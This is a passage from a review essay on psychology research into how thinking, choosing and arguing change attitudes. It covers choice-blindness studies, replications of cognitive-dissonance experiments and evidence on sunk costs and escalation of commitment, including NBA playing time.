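In the mere-thought experiments, people moved further in the direction they already leaned. But people can wish they had a different attitude. A Harry Potter fan who objects to J. K. Rowling's views on sex and gender may still enjoy the books but wish not to. In *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023) investigated whether people can reach the attitude they want by thinking.

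Researchers showed an abstract painting to 119 Canadian students and 514 American adults, who wrote down three good and three bad things about it. The researchers then told participants that the painter had lived in Munich in the 1940s and had either resisted the Nazis or sympathized with them. (The painter was invented, and the painting was by Arshile Gorky.) Participants rated how much they now liked the painting and how much they wanted to like it. They then reread their earlier thoughts, considered how clear and certain each one was, and rated the painting again.

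News that the painter was a Nazi sympathizer immediately lowered people's opinions, but 79 and 66 percent of the two groups wished their opinions were even more negative. These wishes predicted how much people liked the painting later. When two people had liked it equally at both earlier points but one wanted to like it a point more on a nine-point scale, that person ended up liking it more, by about 0.3 points among the students and 0.2 among the American adults.

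Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found the same pattern in another 201 students, including those who did not reread their thoughts. They found a weaker form of it in 1,024 students who judged a politician before and after learning that she shared or opposed their politics.

The researchers assigned the news at random, but they did not assign people's wishes to like or dislike the painting. People who took the news badly may have both wanted to dislike the painting and grown to dislike it more as the news sank in. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues accept that this delayed reaction is possible, but argue that it is still interesting that people's wishes predict its direction and size. Imperfect measurement of the earlier attitudes could also make the wishes look more important than they were, although an analysis that allowed for random error gave similar results.

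One of the politician experiments was preregistered, and its results were less secure. The researchers had planned to check them by removing everyone who failed an attention question, and 251 of the 700 participants failed it. Without those people, the wish was no longer a statistically significant predictor of change. Most of the 251 had left the question blank, and when the researchers removed only those who had answered it wrongly, the result was significant again.

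These participants were making their attitudes more coherent, since a low opinion of the painting fits better with hating Nazism. But everything they had first liked about the painting was still there. They had a good reason to change their opinion only if a painter's politics should count against a picture, and wanting to dislike the painting doesn't settle whether they should.

### Asking for reasons

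When the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to explain why they felt as they did, their attitudes shifted, and the attitudes they reported afterwards predicted their behaviour less well. Wilson's explanation is that people often don't know what causes their feelings, so they come up with reasons that are easy to put into words and adopt whatever attitude those reasons suggest. For example, Ruth might say that she likes Dan because he is reliable, remember how often he turns up late, and conclude that she likes him less than she thought, even though she would still phone him first in a crisis.

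Maio and Olson suspected that looking for reasons was especially likely to change how people rate their values. In *Values with Greg Maio*, an interview on the Opinion Science podcast, Maio describes values as the point where arguments stop. People will defend a policy by appealing to equality, but can rarely say much about why equality matters. If so, someone who looks for reasons to hold a value will find few, and may rate it differently as a result.

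Maio and Olson found that people's ratings of their values changed when they analysed their reasons for them. This is only indirect evidence that people have few reasons for their values, because a person with plenty of reasons might also change their mind after reviewing them. Maio and Olson's second experiment is more informative because they gave some participants supporting reasons. Analysing reasons changed only the values of participants who had not received any.

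In a third experiment, Maio and Olson measured how well people's values predicted their related attitudes. Values predicted attitudes less well after people had analysed their reasons, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation. Reflection made these people's values and attitudes less coherent, perhaps because they chose reasons that would sound good to others.

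Giving reasons for a value can also lead people to act more in line with it. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009), participants divided points between members of two arbitrarily created groups. They shared more equally if they had first given reasons for valuing equality in a typical case than if they had considered an unusual case or had just been thinking about equality. People may find it easier to apply a reason attached to a concrete case than a general defence of an ideal.

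Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who tried to explain in detail how a policy works noticed the gaps in their knowledge and took less extreme political positions. But Double and colleagues point out that some later attempts to replicate this failed, including three preregistered ones by Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio.

### Reasons as a defence

If people hold a value without reasons, someone with reasons should be able to talk them out of it. Maio, however, expected people to be too attached to equality to give it up because of a two-page essay, so he wrote one attacking it, using disputes about hiring and quotas. He recalls that ratings of equality moved by roughly 30 to 50 percent on the scale.

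Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, then tested whether preparation helped. Participants who wrote arguments for equality, or rebutted arguments against it, before reading the attack were less persuaded by it. Reading reasons for and against equality also helped, and participants who both read these reasons and rebutted arguments themselves were the most resistant. The preparation seemed to work by making people argue back. Those who had prepared produced more counterarguments to the attack, and those who produced more counterarguments rated equality as more important afterwards.

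This is unusually direct evidence that thinking about a value can make it harder to shift. It isn't clear evidence of rigidity, because the researchers did not compare strong attacks with weak ones. Someone who has practised rebuttal may be better at spotting bad arguments, or may just have more to say against any argument, good or bad.

Attacking people's values may also be more effective than attacking their individual opinions. Coppock and Green changed people's views of one policy without changing their views of others. Maio describes research in which changing a value changed various related attitudes, and attacking the value sometimes shifted an attitude more easily than arguing about the attitude itself. So a person who has never thought about why equality matters could lose several opinions at once if someone argued against it.

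People can also feel that their views are more deeply grounded than they are. In *Values and attitude certainty*, Blankenship, Kane and Machacek (2022) had 190 students read an attack on civil rights policies and write down their thoughts. Some of the students then received a fake computer-generated score for how far those thoughts reflected their important values. Students who received a high score were clearer about their attitude (6.4 on a nine-point scale) than those who received a low score or none (5.6). The groups' attitudes to the policies did not differ.

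The students with high scores were not significantly more certain that their attitude was correct, though their average certainty was also somewhat higher. In two later experiments, Blankenship and colleagues found that people who felt clearer about their attitude also believed they had thought harder about the message and had resisted it more successfully, so people's sense of having thought something through is poor evidence that they did.

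### What decides between hardening and loosening

The best-supported explanation is that the effect of thinking depends on whether people already have reasons for their view. Tesser's students liked a man because the adjectives on the card were pleasant, and 90 seconds of thought gave them more reasons of the same kind. People who search for their reasons for valuing equality may find very few. Maio and Olson's second experiment supports this explanation because the researchers varied whether participants had reasons, while the rest of the task could stay the same.

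The effect of prior knowledge is less obvious. Brace reports Tesser's view that attitudes polarize little unless a person has a schema, an organized set of general beliefs about a kind of thing. Someone with firm ideas about politicians, for example, can fill in a great deal about a new one. Yet Tesser and Cowan's students polarized more when they had fewer facts. These can both be true if general beliefs supply material to fill in with, while detailed facts about the particular case limit how much of it a person can use. If so, people with strong general views who know little about the particular case are most at risk of thinking themselves into an extreme opinion.

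Commitment probably matters too, but these experiments provide less evidence about it. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues deliberately used a painting nobody had seen and a cause, opposition to Nazism, that nearly everyone already strongly supported. They expect devoted readers of Rowling to react differently, perhaps by deciding that her remarks don't matter much. People often go on wanting attitudes they don't have, for example towards exercise or themselves, so wanting an attitude is not always enough to produce it. People can also commit themselves by means other than private thought, such as giving reasons for a view they did not hold and then coming to believe it.

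## Experiments on how people justify choices they have made

Choosing between options often makes people like the one they chose more and the one they turned down less. This post-decision rationalization makes people's attitudes more coherent with their choices. But if people did it after every choice, they would also become more attached to their mistakes. Researchers have studied it by letting people choose between things they like about equally, by having them argue against their own opinions, and by tricking them into defending answers they never gave.

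### Brehm's free-choice experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, such as a toaster. He then let each woman choose one of two products to keep, and asked her to rate them all again. The women tended to rate the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower, especially if they had liked the two about equally. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives.

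The usual explanation is Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. A woman who takes the toaster instead of a coffee maker knows that the toaster has faults and that she would have enjoyed the coffee. Both thoughts conflict with her choice, and she can feel better by playing them down. An easy choice should cause less spreading because fewer thoughts conflict with it.

Researchers repeated Brehm's result for fifty years. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings would spread apart even if choosing did not change anyone's preferences. Suppose Ruth's real liking is 8 out of 10 for poster A and 6 for poster B, but her ratings vary a little each time. She happens to rate both posters 7 at first, then chooses A because she likes it more.

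| Poster | Real liking throughout | First rating | Ruth's choice | Expected second rating | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | Chosen | 8 | +1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | Rejected | 6 | −1 |

The ratings have spread by two points although Ruth's tastes never changed. Her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed. If people like Ruth picked the poster they liked less a quarter of the time, the ratings would still spread by one point on average.

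Chen and Risen found the same problem in an experiment on four-year-olds. Each child was offered choices among three stickers, A, B and C, that they had seemed to like equally. A child who chose A over B then chose between B and C. Children picked the sticker they had rejected only 37 percent of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But only three rankings put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and C beats B in two of them. Children whose tastes never changed would therefore pick B about a third of the time.

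Many studies had a control group that rated everything twice without choosing, but this did not solve the problem. Researchers usually excluded people who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of the choosers. They could not exclude the equivalent people from the control group, because they did not know what anyone in that group would have chosen.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed. Difficult choices still produced clear spreading and easy choices produced hardly any, as dissonance theory predicts. Noisy ratings alone could therefore produce the pattern that had seemed to support the theory.

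Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, although a version of it can be recovered. Chen and Risen also tested their objection on people, so it does not depend only on the proof.

### What remains without the artefact

Chen and Risen had students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the two prints they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half the students made this choice before the second ranking, and the other half made it afterwards. The table shows how many places the chosen and rejected prints moved apart between the two rankings.

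| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (80 students, who expected to receive one of their 12 choices) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Experiment 2 (100 students, who expected to receive the print they chose) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The students who chose last ranked the prints both times before choosing, so choosing cannot have caused their spreading. The effect of choosing is the difference between the two columns. It was indistinguishable from zero in the first experiment and about one place in the second, where it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

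Another solution is to prevent people's preferences from guiding their choices. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants rated holiday destinations before and after making a blind choice. Izuma and Murayama explain that participants thought they were choosing between two destinations that flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second, but the screen showed nonsense letters. Participants still came to like destinations more when they believed they had chosen them, and this didn't happen when a computer chose for them. The statistical evidence was weak, though, and was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction.

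Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had removed the artefact and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review of studies that had not removed it estimated 0.61. A much larger review by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, covered 43 artefact-free studies with 2,191 participants. It estimated an effect of 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no evidence of publication bias. An effect of 0.40 means that the average person who has made a choice shows more spreading than about 66 percent of people in a comparison group. Choosing does change what people like, but by about two-thirds as much as the older studies suggested.

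How long the change lasts is less clear. *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, a report by PsyPost, describes a study in which people still rated holiday destinations more highly three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves. Izuma and Murayama doubt that the study removed the artefact. People made the control choices three years after the others, and may have chosen more or less carefully by then. The study also did not report a significant difference from the control condition after three years.

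The effect may not require much reflection. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports it in seven experiments with 189 infants too young to talk. The effect also falls short of rigidity, since someone who likes a poster slightly more because she chose it might still swap it for a better one. A stricter test of rigidity is whether people keep investing in a bad choice.

### Arguing against one's own view

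In induced-compliance experiments, researchers get people to act against their attitudes, usually by writing an essay. Suppose a researcher asks Ruth, a student who opposes higher tuition fees, to write arguments for raising them. If the researcher simply tells her to do it, she can tell herself she had to. If the researcher reminds her that she is free to refuse and she agrees anyway, she has no such excuse. Dissonance theorists therefore expect her to become more favourable to higher fees when she feels free to refuse.

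Earlier experiments seemed to confirm this, often with very few participants. In one published by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper in 1983, 30 students wrote about banning alcohol on campus, with ten in each condition. The effect was 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of this experiment. Reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 remained in the main analysis. Most laboratories asked about raising tuition fees, and most measured students' attitudes at least a week before the experiment.

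Students spent up to five minutes writing. Some wrote in favour of the unpopular policy after a reminder that they could refuse, and others did so after a plain instruction. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested other issues for the university to consider. (Researchers have since given language models similar essay tasks.)

| Average score | Essay for the policy, free to refuse | Essay for the policy, told to write | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
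|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but made no difference to their attitudes. The results are consistent with an effect of choice of at most about 0.1 standard deviations, whereas earlier reviews had estimated 0.5 to 0.8. Excluding students who had refused or ignored the instructions did not change this, and the results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

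Writing in favour of the policy did have an effect. Students who did so while free to refuse ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote the neutral essay, or about half a point on the nine-point scale. On average, they still strongly opposed the policy. Support rose even in the neutral group, perhaps because students started so near the bottom of the scale that random variation in their answers was more likely to raise their scores than lower them.

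Students who argued against their own view reported feeling more discomfort, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the ones who felt worst were the least favourable to the policy afterwards, and discomfort did not explain the effect of the essay. These results could still fit the theory, because students rated their discomfort only after reporting their attitudes, and changing their attitude may already have made some of them feel better.

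### The critics and the reply

In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered commentaries on the replication from several researchers. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who had simply been told to write still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too, which would explain why both groups changed equally. Sleegers and colleagues found that these students did feel freer than equivalent groups in most earlier experiments. But they also found nine studies in which the equivalent group felt even freer, and researchers had interpreted all nine as supporting dissonance theory.

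Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who wrote for the policy, those who felt freer changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this is only a correlation. Students with strong opinions may feel less free when arguing against them and also be less likely to change them.

The two objections are also hard to combine. If attitudes change more as people feel freer, the reminder should have had some effect, since it raised felt freedom by two points on a nine-point scale. The Harmon-Joneses' objection works better if everyone's attitudes change equally above some threshold of freedom, but then the pattern Pauer and colleagues found needs a different explanation.

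Other suggested causes of the failure were the pandemic, the length of the essays and a short task that students did first. Sleegers and colleagues point out that if a short task beforehand can remove the effect, the effect would rarely occur in ordinary life, because people have nearly always just been doing something else.

Sleegers and colleagues also examined 104 studies of this kind, including their own. The earlier ones had an average of about 17 participants per condition, and none was preregistered. A study would need about 86 per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and only theirs had that many. They do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one kind of experiment. But the earlier studies are too small to outweigh the replication, and it is now hard to maintain that freedom of choice reliably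 makes people adopt the views they argue for.

### Defending an answer one never gave

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for another, then ask the person to explain the choice. The first, by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in 2005, used pairs of photographs of faces. Participants chose the face they found more attractive and sometimes received the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

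*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to political opinions. In two experiments, 372 people recruited mainly at a Swedish university used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 statements, including one that the state should take back control of schools from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant, but the tablet had moved two of those answers to the other side of the scale. Someone who had marked 80 out of 100 might see a mark at 25.

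Half the participants only read out the answer and confirmed what it meant. The other half also explained why they held that view. Anyone could press a button to change an answer, and participants corrected 48 percent of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second. Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. Combining the two experiments gives these approximate shifts towards the altered answer, on the 100-point scale:

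| What the participant did | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the altered answer and only confirmed it | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted the altered answer and argued for it | 30 | 20 |
| Corrected the altered answer, asked only to confirm | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected the altered answer, also asked for reasons | 4 | 2 |

After a week, 41 percent of the altered answers that participants had accepted in the first experiment, and 47 percent in the second, were still on the opposite side from where the participant had begun. Among unaltered answers, 12 and 17 percent had switched sides.

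These comparisons somewhat overstate how clear the effect is, because participants chose whether to accept an altered answer. Those who accepted one had been less confident in their original view and might have been easier to sway anyway. The fairest test compares all the altered answers, including those participants corrected, with the unaltered ones, because the tablet randomly selected which answers to alter. In that comparison, altering an answer shifted attitudes by 12 to 13 points after a few minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week, so there is a lasting effect, but a smaller one.

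The same caution applies to the effect of giving reasons. Strandberg and colleagues chose at random who had to give them, but those people also corrected slightly more of the altered answers, so the ones who still accepted an altered answer may have been unusually easy to persuade. Across all the altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the shift minutes later, a difference that was not statistically significant in either experiment. People who talked for longer in favour of an accepted answer did not shift more.

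In the second experiment, participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For each puzzle a person solved, their odds of correcting an altered answer were about 50 percent higher. Strandberg and colleagues could not tell whether good reasoners remembered their original answers better or had more developed beliefs to check the altered ones against. Puzzle scores did not predict how far people's views shifted, and political involvement did not predict whether people corrected the answers.

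The participants really did reason, but in defence of a view the experimenters had planted. They gave arguments about schools or the environment that someone who had always held the view might have given. In earlier choice-blindness experiments, Johansson, Hall and colleagues compared people's explanations of real and switched choices and found little difference in meaning or emotion. So even if Ruth can give good reasons for state control of schools, this doesn't show that they led her to support it. She may have found them afterwards, and they may now be helping to keep her view in place.

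Her response is reasonable, because a record of one's own answer is usually good evidence of what one thinks. Someone who weighted the record and her memory equally would move about halfway between them. Strandberg and colleagues are encouraged that people can find reasons for positions they had rejected, in a period when political opponents seldom do. People's unaltered answers barely moved over the week, so their attitudes would have looked settled in a panel study. Yet those attitudes shifted once people believed they had already changed sides.

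Choice blindness experiments also partly answer Chen and Risen's objection. Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose between pairs of faces, sometimes presented the rejected face as the one they had chosen, and then had them choose from the same pairs again. After a switch, people were more likely to choose the face they had first rejected, and they rated it as more attractive. Noise in the first ratings can't easily explain this, because it would have favoured the faces people originally chose.

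### Judgments that shift before the decision

People may start to justify a choice before they have made it. The legal scholar Dan Simon, the psychologist Keith Holyoak and their colleagues studied this with an invented court case in which a company, Quest, sued an investor, Smith, who had posted a damaging message about it on an internet bulletin board. The verdict depended on several separate questions, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints, or more like a telephone system.

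Participants had already judged these questions in unrelated stories, where their answers to one had done little to predict their answers to another. By the time they reached a verdict, they tended to accept the arguments for whichever side they favoured, Smith or Quest, and reject the arguments for the other. Simon and Holyoak called this a coherence shift. The shift had already begun when participants had only a preliminary leaning and expected more information before they decided.

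What participants learned about Smith personally also affected their answers to questions that had nothing to do with him. Smith's motives have no bearing on whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper, so the extra coherence was unjustified. Coppock and Green found no such spread from one policy opinion to others. The results may differ because Simon and Holyoak's participants had to combine all their answers into a single verdict, whereas people can judge policies on railways and veterans' hospitals separately.

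Coherence shifts seem to be short-lived. When Simon, Holyoak and colleagues had people choose between two job offers, they came to think better of their preferred job's features, such as its salary or commute. These changes largely faded within a week. Someone who reconsidered the decision later could therefore start almost afresh, unless they had already acted on it, announced it or kept thinking about it.

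The shifts also affect how to interpret Brehm's experiment, because a woman comparing a toaster with a coffee maker may start to favour the toaster, and overlook its faults, while she is still deciding. Lee and Holyoak (2024) note that psychologists have commonly treated the spreading of alternatives as dissonance reduction, which is supposed to follow a choice. Some brain-imaging evidence also suggests that preferences change during a decision rather than after it.

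### Three explanations compared

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in the 1960s as an alternative to dissonance theory. He thought that people often infer their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they have done. If Ruth sees that she chose the toaster, she concludes that she must like toasters. Simon and Holyoak explain their results by constraint satisfaction, the process in Read and Monroe's models by which beliefs adjust to one another.

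| | Dissonance | Self-perception | Constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why attitudes change | Conflict with one's own behaviour is unpleasant | Behaviour is evidence of what one thinks | Beliefs, goals and the leading option pull on one another |
| When they change | Mostly after the choice | After the choice | While deciding, and possibly afterwards |
| Is discomfort needed? | Yes | No | No |
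| Should freedom to refuse matter? | Yes, in most versions | Yes, because an order explains the behaviour | Only if it affects how the beliefs fit together |

Both of the older theories have trouble explaining the replication by Vaidis and colleagues. Self-perception theory also predicts that freedom should matter, because an observer would learn less about Ruth's opinions from an essay she had to write than from one she agreed to write. Vaidis and colleagues argue that the students' discomfort counts against self-perception theory, but the theory denies only that discomfort is needed to produce the change. Festinger's original theory fits the results better than its successors do, because it emphasized inconsistency more than free choice.

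A simpler possibility is self-persuasion, in which people asked to think of arguments for a view find some of them convincing. This would explain why writing in favour of the policy made students more favourable to it whether or not they felt they had a choice. It could also explain why, in the choice-blindness experiments, people who argued for a planted answer shifted their views more.

Self-perception theory fits the rest of the choice-blindness results well, because people who merely confirmed a false record of their opinion also moved towards it. The theory cannot easily explain why attitudes shift before there is any behaviour to observe, as constraint satisfaction predicts they will. But constraint satisfaction does not by itself explain why people believe a false record, though once they do, it would lead them to bring their other beliefs into line with it.

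The theories also predict different responses from Ruth to a good argument against a choice she has made. If she is avoiding dissonance, she should resist the argument most when accepting it would make her feel foolish, and less if someone else made the choice for her. If she is inferring her attitude from her behaviour, an argument that gets her to act differently should also change her mind. If her beliefs are supporting one another, she should give way only if the argument is strong enough to outweigh them, as in the network model.

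## Experiments and field studies on persisting with a failing course

Escalation of commitment is the term researchers use for putting more money into a bad decision because you made it. It can do much more harm than liking a poster slightly more because you chose it. Carrying on after bad news looks like rigidity, but some people have good reason to continue, so a study has to distinguish them from people who ignore the news.

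### Staw's experiment

In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as the financial officer of an invented company. The company had two struggling divisions, consumer products and industrial products, and $10 million to invest in one of them. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that a different officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw results for the next five years, in which either the chosen division recovered and the other declined, or the reverse. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

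Students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw attributed this to self-justification, because taking the money away would mean admitting a mistake, while adding more would let them keep hoping to be proved right.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online, following a plan fixed in advance. The table shows how much of the $20 million participants gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

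| | Chose the division themselves | Inherited someone else's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Division had done well | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Division had done badly | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People again gave more to a division they had chosen, by 0.41 standard deviations. But having chosen the division raised the amount they gave it by $2.5 million when it had done well and $1.4 million when it had done badly. If people were justifying their mistakes, the increase should have been larger after a failure. Even those who had picked a failing division gave it less than half the money, whereas Staw's students had given more to failing divisions than to successful ones.

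The evidence for the effect of responsibility may have the same flaw that Chen and Risen found in Brehm's free-choice experiments. People who chose a division presumably thought it was the better bet. People who inherited one got it at random, so perhaps half of them would have chosen the other. Suppose everyone gives a failing division $9 million if it was their favourite and $7 million if it wasn't. Those who chose it will give it $9 million, and those who inherited it will average $8 million. Responsibility will seem to have added $1 million, even though nobody gave more to justify an earlier choice. A fairer test would compare the choosers only with inheritors who would have made the same choice.

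*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who gave more money to whichever division had done well. The average effect across the two replications, weighted by sample size, is about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 in Staw's experiment.

Staw had students who made the first choice write a brief justification of it, but Białek and colleagues left this step out. If giving reasons is what commits people to a choice, omitting the step might have removed the effect. Neither replication tested this by asking only some participants for reasons.

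### When carrying on is right

Staw's task has no correct answer, because a struggling division might need research money more than a healthy one. To call persistence a mistake, a researcher has to know how much continuing would cost and how much it would bring in. *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment* (Camerer and Weber, 1998) illustrates this with the film *Titanic*. A studio plans to spend $150 million on a film that it expects to earn $200 million. Partway through, it has spent $200 million and needs another $85 million to finish the film, which is worth nothing unfinished. In a second case, the studio has also learned that audiences will be small.

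| Millions of dollars | Film should still earn 200 | Film should now earn 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of finishing | 85 | 85 |
| Loss if the studio stops | 200 | 200 |
| Loss if the studio finishes | 85 | 225 |

In the first case the studio should finish, although it will lose money on the film. The mistake was the original budget. In the second case it should stop, because it would be paying $85 million to get $60 million. The $200 million already spent is gone in both cases and should not affect either decision.

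A project can also be worth finishing for the information it provides. Camerer and Weber imagine a restaurant chain that is renovating one dining room and finds that the work costs more than that restaurant will earn back. Finishing could still make sense, because the chain will learn whether to renovate its other restaurants.

### Sunk costs and waste

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover. In 1985, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer defined the sunk-cost effect as a tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* separates two kinds of sunk-cost situation. One is using something already paid for, such as going to a play when you would rather have dinner with a friend. The other is continuing a project, such as the supersonic airliner Concorde, which kept receiving money after its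 costs had risen and its commercial prospects had become doubtful.

The sunk-cost effect differs from self-justification. In Staw's experiment the company had spent $10 million whoever made the decision, so the sunk cost cannot explain a difference between people who chose the division and people who inherited it. Arkes and Blumer instead varied the cost and kept the decision the same. They gave a discount to randomly selected buyers of season tickets at a theatre. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. Camerer and Weber object that the discount may have made people suspect the plays weren't very good. Telling every customer that some people were getting discounts would have dealt with this.

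The sunk cost effect depends on the situation. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a replication of problems discussed by the economist Richard Thaler, people were more willing to travel through a snowstorm to a game if they had bought the ticket than if it was a gift. But most said they would stop playing tennis after injuring an elbow, even though they had paid $300 for a club membership. People said they would keep uncomfortable shoes longer if the shoes were expensive, but they didn't expect to wear them more.

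Many people persist because they dislike waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of Arkes's 1996 studies and replicated the results of two, including the one about sunk costs. Participants in that study rated minimizing waste as their most important reason. Dislike of waste could affect someone who inherited a project as much as someone who started it.

Larger reviews support the sunk-cost effect. It appears clearly across 98 estimates, but its size depends on whether people are using something they have paid for or continuing a project. In the first case, it fades with time. Older adults are less prone to it than younger ones, which counts against the idea that people become more rigid in every respect as they age.

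*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of over 35 years of research on escalation, which had proposed many possible causes, from sunk costs to how near a project is to completion. The causes are hard to separate because a project that has used up most of its budget is usually also nearly finished, and so costs less to complete. A meta-analysis also has the weaknesses of the studies it combines. If journals mostly published experiments in which responsibility mattered, the estimate of its average effect will be too high.

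The new replications therefore deserve considerable weight, and they support an effect of sunk costs more strongly than an effect of personal responsibility. Dhanda and colleagues also tried to replicate an experiment in which people imagine having a $10 bet on whether a bus will come soon and must decide whether to continue it. The original study found that people were more willing to continue a bet they had started themselves, but the replication, with 568 participants, did not find this.

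### Do basketball teams overplay expensive players?

Professional basketball offers a test with real money and detailed records. Each year, teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns picking new players in a draft, and early picks cost more. A team should then give the most court time to the players who perform best, regardless of what it gave up to get them.

Barry Staw and Ha Hoang reported in 1995 that NBA teams gave more playing time to players picked earlier in the draft, even after accounting for performance, injuries and trades. They studied players drafted between 1980 and 1986. For each place earlier in the draft, a player got about 23 more minutes on court in his second season and 14 more in his fifth. By this estimate, the first pick would play about 640 minutes more in his second season than an equally good player picked 29th. Few players get more than 3,000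 minutes in a season.

Camerer and Weber suspected that teams had sensible reasons for giving early draft picks more playing time. Bad teams generally pick first and have weak substitutes. Fans may buy tickets to see a famous newcomer. Scouts may also have noticed talent that hasn't yet appeared in a player's statistics. Using data on 229 players drafted between 1986 and 1991, they first predicted each player's performance from his past record, draft position and other information. They then checked whether draft position still affected playing time after accounting for that prediction.

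Camerer and Weber had expected the effect to disappear, but about half of it remained. Each earlier place in the draft was associated with 14 more minutes of playing time in the second season and only 2 more by the fifth, and the effect was statistically clear only in the second and third seasons. They also reasoned that a player's draft place should matter less to a team that got him in a trade, because that team didn't use its own draft pick on him. They found no clear sign of this. Teams may have expected too much of early picks and been slow to revise their opinions, which would be a form of rigidity but wouldn't depend on anyone needing to justify a choice.

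Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, used a different method on 409 NBA players drafted between 1995 and 2005. The last player picked in the first round and the first picked in the second should be about equally good, but only the first-round player gets a guaranteed three-year contract. If sunk costs matter, playing time should drop sharply from the first of these players to the second. Leeds and colleagues found no such drop, and no advantage for players picked in the lottery, the earliest part of the first round. The few significant differences were in the opposite direction from what a sunk-cost effect would predict.

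This is weaker evidence against Staw and Hoang than it looks. The effect they found grew gradually with each place in the draft, so it need not produce a sudden drop between rounds. The estimates are also imprecise. First-round players got 1.8 percentage points more of the available playing time in their second season than comparable second-round players, with a margin of error of about 11.5 points either way, so the true advantage could be as large as about 500 minutes a season. Many second-round picks never play at all, so those who do may be better than their statistics suggest.

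Studies of salaries have again found an effect on playing time. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) reports that, after accounting for teammates' performance, the better-paid of two players who performed equally well got slightly more time on court. Keefer (2021), in *Sunk costs in the NBA*, used a sudden rise in the league's limit on team salaries, which came from new television contracts and was unrelated to how well anyone played. The average pay increase of 82 percent added 1.93 minutes per game, about as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in a player's productivity.

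*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League* used the same kind of comparison as Leeds and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion. Near the boundary between the first two rounds of the draft, a player who took up 10 percent more of his team's salary cap started 2.7 more games, though first-round players were no more productive than second-round players.

Most of this evidence suggests that teams overplay expensive players, though in basketball probably by no more than a few minutes a game. It doesn't show why they do this. General managers usually choose the players and coaches decide who plays, so a coach who favours an expensive player is often not defending his own choice. Coaches who were also general managers would be the best test, but they make up only about 6 percent of the seasons in Leeds and colleagues' data.

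### Does thinking about it help?

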